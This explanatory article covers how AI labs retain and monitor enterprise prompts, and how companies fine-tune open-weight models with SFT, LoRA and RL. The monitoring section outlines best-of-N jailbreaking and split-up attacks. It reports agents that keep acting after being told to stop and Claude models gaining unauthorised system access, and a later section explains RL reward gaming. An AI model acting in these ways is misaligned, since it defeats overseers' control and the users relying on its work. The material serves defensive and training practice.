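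Vercel concludes that teams send most of their work to cheap models and save frontier models for calls where mistakes would be serious. That is plausible, but the totals would look the same if half the customers used only cheap models and the other half used only Anthropic's. The number of models each customer uses is better evidence, and it shows that at least the heaviest users mix models. Constellation Research reports that teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month on the gateway regularly used one model on average, while those making more than 10 million used 35.

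Constellation Research rightly warns against reading open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway as their share of the whole market. Vercel's customers are not typical of businesses as a whole, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, and Vercel profits when others do the same. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from a lab or run open models on their own machines, so they could overstate or understate the use of open models. A few heavy users can also move the totals. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had one in production. The token share also changes quickly, and it reached 62% on 22 August.

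These figures also measure the use of open models rather than their training. A company can pick a DeepSeek model from Vercel's list and use it unchanged. Its prompts still go to an outside firm that runs the model, so it is renting as a Claude customer does, but more cheaply. At Fireworks, another firm that runs models for customers, more than 95% of traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. But Fireworks sells this customisation, so it attracts companies that want it.

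## What frontier labs retain and why

A company that uses a lab's closed model must accept the lab's rules on storing prompts, and those rules changed quickly in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, even for businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it widely, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The retention rule applied wherever customers bought the models, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the logs stay with the cloud provider. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period. It may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years.

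Anthropic didn't silently switch anyone to retention. A request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention failed, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Customers kept zero data retention for older Claude models, and they could turn on retention in one workspace without affecting most of their others. But a company that wanted the best Claude model had to give up its exemption.

The rule changed nothing for many business users. Claude's chat window for companies already used standard retention, so if the manufacturer's lawyer had been pasting contracts into it, Anthropic was storing them before June. The rule affected companies that had arranged ZDR, which tend to have the most to protect.

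Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (2026) reports that Microsoft worried staff would share confidential information with the model. The block covered employees' use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where they could still choose Claude models with ZDR. Microsoft went on selling Fable 5 to its own customers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Over Data Retention Concerns* (2026). A Microsoft notice warns administrators of its office software that with models like Fable 5, "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed". The administrators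 have to switch Fable 5 on themselves.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It keeps some questions private, and running the tests would have left a copy of them with the model's developer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this decision and adds that many businesses also declined to use the model.

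### Misuse that no single request reveals

Labs already screen each request as it arrives. A classifier can refuse an open demand for malicious code, but it has more trouble with an attack split into harmless-looking requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a network defender might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. A system can connect them only if it still has some record of the first when the second arrives.

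Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each attempt separately may block nearly all of them and miss the one that works. A monitoring system with access to the prompt history would detect the hundreds of near-copies. Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to spot because the attackers can spread their work over several accounts.

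The case for retaining data applies even to customers with trustworthy staff, because an attacker may be using their account. Suppose a thief steals the digital key that the manufacturer's software uses to call Claude. For months that key has sent supplier contracts during office hours, and now it sends questions about breaking into networks at three in the morning. The same questions might be normal from a security firm, so they stand out here only by comparison with the account's earlier traffic. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials.

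The labs also worry about what their models do when no attacker is involved. OpenAI wants to catch an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Software may be able to detect this only by looking back over a long task. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

This is a good argument for monitoring over time, and OpenAI accepts it even though it was competing for customers annoyed by Anthropic's rule. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's Chinese-language article *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour across time without retaining some information.

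This is a weaker argument for having the lab keep the full text. A lab could store a short label for each request, such as "asked about a software weakness", and delete the text. But an investigator may need the text to tell an attacker from someone a company hired to test its security. Anthropic decided to keep it. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

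### Monitoring without handing over the logs

OpenAI instead announced on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which compares related interactions rather than looking at them one at a time, as OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers did.

If the manufacturer used it, its prompts and answers would stay in storage that the manufacturer controls. Automated software would scan them for patterns of misuse. When it found one, OpenAI would receive the alert's category and severity, but none of the text, and would use them to decide whether to act against the account. The manufacturer would receive the full alert and could look up the conversations in its own records. The August preview also described a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff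 do not have.

Appeals could be awkward for a company that wants to keep its text private. The manufacturer's own engineers may have triggered the alert while testing the security of their factory's controllers. OpenAI can't tell, because it has only the label. The manufacturer could send material that explains the alert, but a list of flaws in its factory is the kind of document it wanted ZDR to protect. Before signing up, a company should ask what explanation OpenAI will accept without seeing the text, and whether its service will continue during an appeal.

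Bloomberg first reported Anthropic's answer the day after OpenAI's post, and Anthropic formally announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group of large US banks. The banks' security chiefs wanted to know "who holds the data, who holds the keys", in the words of the group's president, Scott DePasquale. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight of the group's members spent months on such questions.

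Under this design, the customer can keep its logs in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. The 30-day retention period still applies. Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits law firms and drug companies, because legal privilege and safety regulations often limit whether outsiders, such as Anthropic's reviewers, may read their documents.

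Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and reading the logs. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. Signing up may not provide all three, so a company should check each setting.

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. That fairly described Anthropic's June rule, but a week after his comments, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards brought Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position.

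### Staff who cannot look and software that must

Both labs offer arrangements in which their employees do not read the customer's text, but their software still has to read it to find suspicious patterns. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* draws this distinction and points out that neither announcement explained how the software would access text that the lab says it cannot see.

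Giving the customer the encryption keys only partly solves the problem, because the monitoring software, like the model, can only work on readable text and so needs either the key or the decrypted text. The customer can still withdraw the key and, if it keeps good logs, will have a record of each time the key was used. A thief who copied the stored data also couldn't read it.

The customer then has to consider what the software can send out. A label such as "possible intrusion, high severity" reveals almost nothing about a supplier contract, but an excerpt or summary could reveal the customer's whole negotiating position. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you". That is reassuring about where the monitoring happens, but the customer still has to trust a program it did not write.

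Some technology could reduce the need for that trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, considers confidential computing and remote attestation for safety checks. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there. A customer could release its key only if the statement matched the program it had approved.

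Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. A lab has to keep changing its detection software as attackers change their methods, so a customer's inspection of one version does not cover the next. Gogia likewise considers the architecture feasible and the verification hard. When the two plans appeared, neither lab had published an independent audit of its design or its exact criteria for calling something unsafe.

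For most companies, letting a second program read their prompts and output only a label is still much better than letting the lab keep a log of the prompts. The model has to process each prompt anyway to answer it, so a company that accepts this gives up little more by letting the second program read it too.

### The companies that wanted a firmer promise

Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, several large customers were still restricting their use of AI models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* (2026). Reuters' summary of the report, *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), says they threatened to restrict or stop using advanced models unless Anthropic and OpenAI guaranteed not to misuse the customers' intellectual property. Li Jia's Chinese-language account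 of the same report, *AI数据隐私担忧升温* (2026), gives each company's reasons.

Palantir asked for the most, demanding an irrevocable commitment to zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic, and it stopped offering Fable to customers through its platform. It had previously sought the same guarantee for all of Anthropic's models. Meanwhile, it obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with zero retention. Palantir also gives its own customers a guide to negotiating ZDR terms.

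Nvidia used Fable only for less sensitive jobs, such as work on open-source software. It used its own Nemotron models for important internal tasks, such as monitoring its supply chain. Justin Boitano, a vice-president for enterprise AI at Nvidia, thinks zero data retention (ZDR) should be on by default.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government, barred employees from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software. An unnamed large US electricity company dropped plans to test Fable on critical grid infrastructure because Anthropic would not promise irrevocable zero data retention. The company continued to use Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.

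Other companies had set stricter limits. The drug maker Novo Nordisk let staff use Claude with public and general material but not with proprietary data. The defence company Northrop Grumman had long run open models on servers with no internet connection.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all offer alternatives to the labs. Li reports that Microsoft was using worries about data to try to win over OpenAI's customers, and pitched at least one of them a system that runs entirely on private servers. The electricity company and the ARC Prize Foundation are better evidence that the retention rule itself deterred customers, because neither had a rival model to promote.

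Most of them also restricted Fable for particular kinds of work without abandoning Anthropic. A sensible company would treat any supplier it only partly trusts this way. The manufacturer could likewise let staff use Fable for published regulations but keep acquisition papers away from it.

A lab will find it harder to make an irrevocable promise, because it will want to be able to respond if it later discovers attackers hiding among its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. But a promise the lab can withdraw is a poor basis for a customer to build a system that will take two years to finish.

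### The rules at the end of 2026

In late November Anthropic still required 30 days' retention by default. It had added its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to its list of covered models on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026). Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready for them, eligible customers could use ZDR with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but only for their own internal business applications. A software company that built Fable into a product for other businesses needed separate terms with Anthropic. Anthropic reserved the right to change or withdraw the ZDR exception, including in response to misuse.

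Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet broadly available. Anthropic had promised a phased launch beginning in the autumn, and companies could apply through a form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but applying did not guarantee access. A company planning around the new system in December therefore needed to get a date from its account manager rather than rely on the September announcement.

OpenAI had got further. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (2026) noted that the technical details were not public at the August preview. OpenAI promised a white paper in September. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation cited a technical white paper and listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option. Customers who choose it have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements, and OpenAI still has to approve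 each customer for ZDR.

OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also conditional. The company can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives written notice. It has two arrangements for doing so. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, logs are encrypted and staff do not normally review them. For at least one service, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, according to its documentation. Under Safety Retention, staff may read text that OpenAI's classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose this arrangement if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

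| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the lab's staff can see | Who investigates a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Flagged conversations, through a logged route | Approved reviewers; on Bedrock, AWS staff may review |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer's cloud account | No review by Anthropic's staff needed | The customer |
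| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted logs managed by OpenAI | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Automated systems |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if classifiers flag it | The flagged text | OpenAI's staff |

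For these customers, Anthropic retains text from its best models by default but grants exceptions, while OpenAI grants zero data retention to those it approves and reserves the right to make exceptions to zero retention. For a company with both Anthropic's exception and OpenAI's approval, the policies differed less in December than the summer's headlines suggested. Neither standard policy would give Palantir the irrevocable promise it wanted, though a large customer may get better terms in its own contract.

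### A deletion date and a court order

A court can override a lab's promise to delete text after 30 days. In 2025, when the New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, the court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. These included conversations that users had erased, even though the users were not parties to the case. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never had their data.

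A court order can make a lab keep a customer's contracts for much longer than the customer agreed to, even if the lab has broken no promise. An intruder who gets into the logs on the tenth day can also steal text that was due for deletion on the thirtieth. Encryption and access rules lower these risks. Text that the lab never stored can't leak from its logs, and a court can't order the lab to preserve text it has already deleted.

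The new designs fall somewhere between these cases. Neither lab has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. The customer also takes on a legal risk. If the manufacturer keeps every prompt for 30 days and then gets into a dispute with a supplier, the supplier's lawyers may ask for those prompts, including the one in which someone asked how weak the manufacturer's case was. Companies already face this problem with email, and they should apply the same deletion and legal hold rules to the new logs. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer rather than removing it.

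### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR covers only particular services, and a company can easily use one that isn't covered without noticing. Many features require the lab to store data. For instance, a batch job lets the manufacturer submit thousands of contracts at once and collect the answers later, so the lab has to keep the answers until then. OpenAI and Anthropic document the following retention periods, which apply even to customers with ZDR.

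| What the company uses | What stays with the lab |
|---|---|
| Batch jobs | Anthropic: 29 days. OpenAI: until the customer deletes them |
| Code that the model runs on the lab's machines | Anthropic: up to 30 days. OpenAI: until the temporary workspace expires |
| Agents that the lab hosts | Sessions or stored data, until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning and evaluation services | Stored data, until the customer deletes it |
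| OpenAI's background mode, for long requests | The response, for about ten minutes |

The examples a company uploads for fine-tuning or evaluation may contain its judgement in the most concentrated form, as with the lawyer's 2,000 decisions on contract clauses. If a company uses ZDR for its daily prompts but uploads such a file, the lab still stores what may be the company's most valuable material.

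Staff can also lose the protection of a ZDR agreement by using a product it does not cover. Anthropic's ZDR for developers does not cover the chat interfaces in its Team and Enterprise plans, its add-in for Excel, or the console where programmers try out prompts. It covers Claude Code only in certain set-ups. ZDR also has to be enabled separately for each organisation a company registers, so a new subsidiary starts without it. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover consumer plans, even paid ones, so an employee who uses a personal subscription for company work gets none of the protection the employer negotiated.

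Under Anthropic's arrangement for health records, the system rejects most requests that involve an unsupported feature. Under ZDR, it allows such requests with little warning, and Anthropic treats the customer as having chosen to step outside the agreement for that data. A programmer who adds code execution to the contract reviewer may not realise that he has made this choice on the legal department's behalf. It would be safer for the company to block such features in its own software.

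Anthropic can also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). False alarms are therefore a confidentiality problem, particularly for a company whose ordinary work involves security flaws or dangerous chemicals.

Labs also retain metadata. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that it is hard to establish exactly what they collect from business customers. Anthropic told customers that it aggregates and anonymises usage data, while OpenAI described the purpose as "to better understand how our services are used". But Li reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company also uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one it used on the Navier–Stokes problem. A company worried about its know-how should ask which metadata fields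 the lab collects and what it does with each, because an agreement about prompts and outputs may not cover metadata.

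## How a company trains an open model on its own data

A company that doesn't want to depend on a lab's retention terms can train an open-weight model instead. It first writes a test and uses it to choose a base model. Then it gathers training data and, if it has enough text, runs continued pre-training on its own documents. Next it trains the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), on scored attempts (reinforcement learning, or RL), or on both. Before deploying the model, it checks which old abilities the model has lost. Most companies can skip at least one stage. The manufacturer with the supplier contracts, for example, could probably skip continued pre-training.

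### The test and the base model

The manufacturer should set aside 200 of its lawyer's 2,000 clause decisions before training anything, and use them both to choose a base model and to check the training. It should hold back whole contracts, because suppliers reuse their wording and a model could get a test clause right by remembering a near-copy from the training set. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a precaution for larger collections in *Thomson*, the technical report on Thomson Reuters' model. Before any other selection, they removed training documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, so that no later step could let test material back in.

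The company then runs each candidate base model on its test. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding company compared candidates on its private code, on their knowledge of programming and on how well they kept track of a program's state. Cursor also considered how efficiently each would run, and chose Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that the hedge fund chose Qwen3-235B because academics had already studied how that model responds to fine-tuning. A model that trains predictably may be more useful to a small team than one that scores a few points higher before training.

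The manufacturer should also run the test on a frontier model with a carefully written prompt. If the score is good enough and the manufacturer can accept the lab's terms, it doesn't need to train an open model.

### Turning records into training data

Company records are rarely organized as pairs of questions and answers. A lawyer's decisions, for example, are recorded in tracked changes and emails, and someone has to match each decision to the clause it concerns and to the facts the lawyer knew at the time. Mistakes in this step are harmful because the model will learn to repeat them.

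Bridgewater bought labels from non-experts and found that many were wrong. To catch these mistakes cheaply, it trained a model on the labels and then ran the model on the same examples. Where the model's answer still differed from the label it had been trained on, the example was either difficult or mislabelled, so Bridgewater sent only those examples to its own experts.

A company with many documents but few training examples can have a model write examples from the documents. Thomson Reuters generated questions from passages its experts had written and used each passage as the answer key. The model that later answered a question never saw the passage, so the question had to contain every fact needed to answer it. The manufacturer could similarly turn a memo explaining why it refuses unlimited liability into a question about a draft clause that includes unlimited liability.

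The easiest way to get thousands of good answers is to ask a frontier model, but the labs' terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. It isn't always clear what counts as competing. A manufacturer using a model to check its own contracts isn't selling a rival to Claude, but a software company that sells a general legal assistant comes much closer to doing so.

The restriction may also cover more than copied answers. If a closed model grades a company's rollouts during RL, its outputs influence the new model. A company that wants to train this way, or on the traces of an agent that ran on Claude, should get the lab's written permission first.

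A company can avoid the problem by using open-weight models to write and grade its examples, as long as their licences allow it. Thomson Reuters used only permissively licensed data and models. Harvey used the open-weight Kimi 2.6 as its grader, according to its *Tenet Research Preview*.

### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training trains the model to predict each next token in the company's documents, the same task as in its original training. Nobody has to write example answers, so the company can use almost any document. But this takes a lot of text. Thomson Reuters trained on 200 billion tokens, selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. If the manufacturer signs 20,000 contracts a year, at 10,000 tokens each, that gives it 200 million tokens a year, a thousandth of what Thomson Reuters used, and most of that text repeats the same standard terms.

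Raw documents are also poor training material for a model that already follows instructions, because they look nothing like the conversations from which it learned to do so. Chen and colleagues therefore had models rewrite many of the documents. One model turned a dense court opinion into a case study with headings, a step-by-step analysis, and questions with answers. The final mixture was roughly one-third original documents, one-third rewrites and one-third general material such as web text, mathematics and code. Researchers call the general material replay data because it continues to train the model on what it already knew.

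The model still lost some general ability, so the team merged the new weights with the old ones:

merged weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

Here m is the share of the newly trained model that the company keeps. The team first tried gentler training, with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment), shorter runs or LoRA. These methods protected the model's general abilities but taught it correspondingly less about the field. Training hard and then keeping a modest share of the result worked better. After the same post-training, a model made this way did better on both legal and general tasks than one that had skipped continued pre-training.

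Cursor tested whether continued pre-training helps the later stages by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it on code, followed by the same short SFT and the same RL. The versions that predicted code better after continued pre-training earned higher rewards in RL. A company has good reason to try this stage if it has plenty of text in an unusual field, but not if it has only a few thousand contracts.

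### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, the company gives the model a prompt, x, and an expert's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training reduces this loss:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigns to the expert's next token, given the prompt and the expert's answer so far. Suppose the lawyer's comment on a clause begins with "Accept", and the model assigns that word a probability of 5%. The word then adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 80%, the word adds 0.22.

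The loss counts every token equally, so the model learns the lawyer's stock phrases as thoroughly as her decisions. During training, the model always continues from the lawyer's words, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that no training example covers. This hardly matters for a one-word decision on a clause but matters a lot for an agent that takes 50 steps.

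Thomson Reuters skipped a separate SFT stage because it found that SFT quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad mixture of examples. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting point. Both probabilities can still fall if the worse answer's falls faster, so the team added a small SFT term to help keep the better answer's probability up.

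DPO would suit the manufacturer's file of corrections, since each one already pairs a rejected comment with a better one.

### LoRA

Full training changes every weight in the model. It usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model does, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. For each weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

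W′ = W + BA

In practice, LoRA multiplies the product BA by a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W. A higher rank makes B and A larger, so they can store more of what the model learns.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did as well as full training on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, and in RL it did as well even at rank 1. This is because RL supplies very little information, roughly one bit per rollout if the grader marks each answer right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on that model had 3 million parameters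 to store them.

LoRA did worse than full training when the dataset was too large for its rank. Baseten (2025), which runs and trains models for other companies, saw this when it trained models to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse than full training, while rank 8 and above kept up. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA also did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. Results were also worse when the team applied LoRA only to the attention layers, as many earlier projects had done, and left out the layers that process each token separately. Attention layers relate the tokens of a text to one another.

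LoRA also needs about ten times the learning rate of full training. A company that forgets to raise it may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments, LoRA can match full training using about 67% as much computing power.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. A company should therefore test a LoRA model on tasks it wasn't trained for, as well as on the target task. LoRA is still the obvious choice for the manufacturer's 1,800 training clauses. Even Harvey used it, at rank 64, to train the very large Kimi K3. Cursor and Thomson Reuters, however, updated all their models' weights.

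### Reinforcement learning by comparing attempts

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common starting point for RL, the model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each rollout. Training then compares the rollouts with one another:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model reviews a contract four times and the reviews score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the tokens of the last review more likely and those of the first less likely, while the middle two have no effect. If all four had scored 0.5, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. The company therefore needs tasks that its model sometimes does well and sometimes does badly.

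Companies disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. If the four reviews scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, dividing would give the last an advantage of 1.7, more than the clearly better review got in the first example, for a difference that may be pure chance. Cursor leaves the division out for this reason. Thomson Reuters keeps it because the company trains on many kinds of task at once, and the tasks with the widest spread of scores would otherwise dominate. Harvey also keeps it, but has its grader score near-tied groups a second time. A company training on one task, with one grader, has less need to divide.

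The later methods, GSPO and CISPO, deal with the problem of training on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, which companies often do because rollouts take a long time to generate. At Thomson Reuters, the version could be up to five updates old. To correct for this, training uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. GRPO stops learning from a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it.

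If a token in a good rollout had a probability of 2% when the model wrote it and now has 3%, its ratio is 1.5. GRPO drops the token from the update if the company has set the upper limit at 1.2.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses a single ratio for the whole rollout:

ratio = (P of the rollout now / P of the rollout when written)^(1 / number of tokens)

If the rollout has 100 tokens and only that one has changed, the ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1/100, or about 1.004, so one erratic token has little effect. This is useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In these models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different sub-networks and make its probability jump. Thomson Reuters and Harvey trained such models with GSPO.

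CISPO keeps a separate ratio for each token. It caps the token's weight in the update at 1.2 but still uses the token for training. Rare words reach the limit first because a small change in a small probability makes a large ratio. Some of these words, such as "however", mark a change in the direction of the reasoning. Bridgewater began with GRPO and got better results after switching to a CISPO loss.

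### On-policy distillation

All these RL methods give the model one score for a whole rollout, however long it is. A contract review that scores 0.2 might contain nine good comments and one disastrous one, and the score doesn't show which is which. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, writes a rollout, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The reward for a token is:

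reward = log P(teacher) − log P(student)

If the student gives a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. Unlike in SFT, the student gets feedback on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

On-policy distillation can take much less computing time than RL. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites an experiment by the Qwen team, which trained a small model on mathematics with each method from a similar starting point. RL took 17,920 hours of chip time and brought the model to 67.6% on a competition test, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and brought it to 74.4%.

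But a good teacher must already exist. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a teacher needs more than a higher test score. It must also have thinking patterns compatible with the student's and offer abilities that the student hasn't met in its training. The teacher will usually be an open-weight model, since the company needs its exact probabilities for text that the student wrote. No existing model has the lawyer's unwritten judgement, so the manufacturer would have to train a model on her decisions. Bridgewater combined distillation with training on experts' decisions. It rewarded its model for matching the experts' labels and penalised it for drifting away from a teacher, which was the model's own best earlier version.

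### Where the scores come from

RL needs a grader, and the simplest kind is a program that checks the answer. For example, a program can run tests on the model's code or look up whether a court case the model cites exists. Such checks are cheap and consistent, but they cover only part of most office work.

With expert labels, a program can also grade the model on questions of judgement. Once a lawyer has marked a clause "accept" or "refuse", the program can compare the model's decision with hers. She has to label the clause only once, but the reward will include her mistakes and inconsistencies.

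For longer work, such as a memo, companies write a rubric and have another model grade the answer against it. Harvey's tasks average about 50 pass-or-fail criteria each. Its reward depends on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect answer. For some tasks, Thomson Reuters uses four to six broader criteria, each scored from 1 to 7, and combines the scores with a geometric mean. A single low score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, so good grammar can't make up for a lack of commercial sense. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3.

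A grading model can't reliably check facts without the documents, so Thomson Reuters uses those rubrics to grade the quality of the reasoning and leaves the facts to separate graders that can read the sources. A grading model may also score the same answer differently each time. Chen and colleagues measure this by grading each of several answers repeatedly. If the scores for one answer vary as much as the scores for different answers, the reward is mostly noise, and they reject it. A grader can be consistent but wrong, so they also compare graders' scores with experts' preferences.

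### How a model games its reward

RL makes a model do more of whatever earns a high score, whether or not the company wanted it. Suppose the manufacturer rewards its model for the share of non-standard clauses it finds, and a contract has 40 clauses, five of them non-standard. A review that flags four of the five and nothing else scores 0.8. Flagging all 40 clauses scores 1.0, so training will push the model towards doing that, even though the resulting review is useless.

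The company can fix this by counting false alarms as well. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of real problems the model found with the share of its flags that were right. On this measure, the careful review scores 0.89 and the useless one 0.22.

The next loophole is often harder to foresee. A model rewarded for citing real sources could cite one easily found source repeatedly. Thomson Reuters guarded against this by dividing the number of different sources by a total that grows with repetition. A rollout that cites a single source twice scores 0.71, and one that cites it nine times scores 0.33.

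Even with such guards, models tend to learn the easy part of a reward first. When Thomson Reuters trained its smaller model to support its claims, the model learned to cite a source for almost every claim faster than it learned to cite the right one. The share of claims without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%, while the share with an irrelevant citation fell only from 19% to 14%. Even so, the share of claims that their sources directly supported rose from 47% to 65%.

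Cursor watched its model for unwanted habits during training and added rewards to discourage them as they appeared. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using its other tools and did everything through the command line. Such habits are hard to predict, so a company running RL needs someone to read a sample of rollouts throughout training. For the manufacturer, that person should be a lawyer, since an engineer might not notice that its model's comments have become useless.

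### Why facts need text or retrieval

SFT and RL mainly shape how a model behaves. If a model never produces the fact that a particular supplier has 60-day payment terms, RL can't teach it, because a score of 0.2 doesn't contain the fact and there is no correct attempt to reinforce. SFT can include the fact in a training example, but a light fine-tune often isn't enough for the model to retain new facts. SFT may even train the model to state such details confidently when it hasn't learned them.

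Continued training on documents teaches a model facts, but it has a drawback. Thinking Machines Lab trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the lab's internal documents, then tested it on questions about those documents and on IF-eval, a standard test of following instructions.

| Version of the model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
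| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge of the company but nearly halved its score for following instructions. Adding general chat data to the training prevented most of the damage. The last step used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and no company documents, and it repaired most of the remaining damage. With LoRA, the model learned less and still lost some of its earlier abilities.

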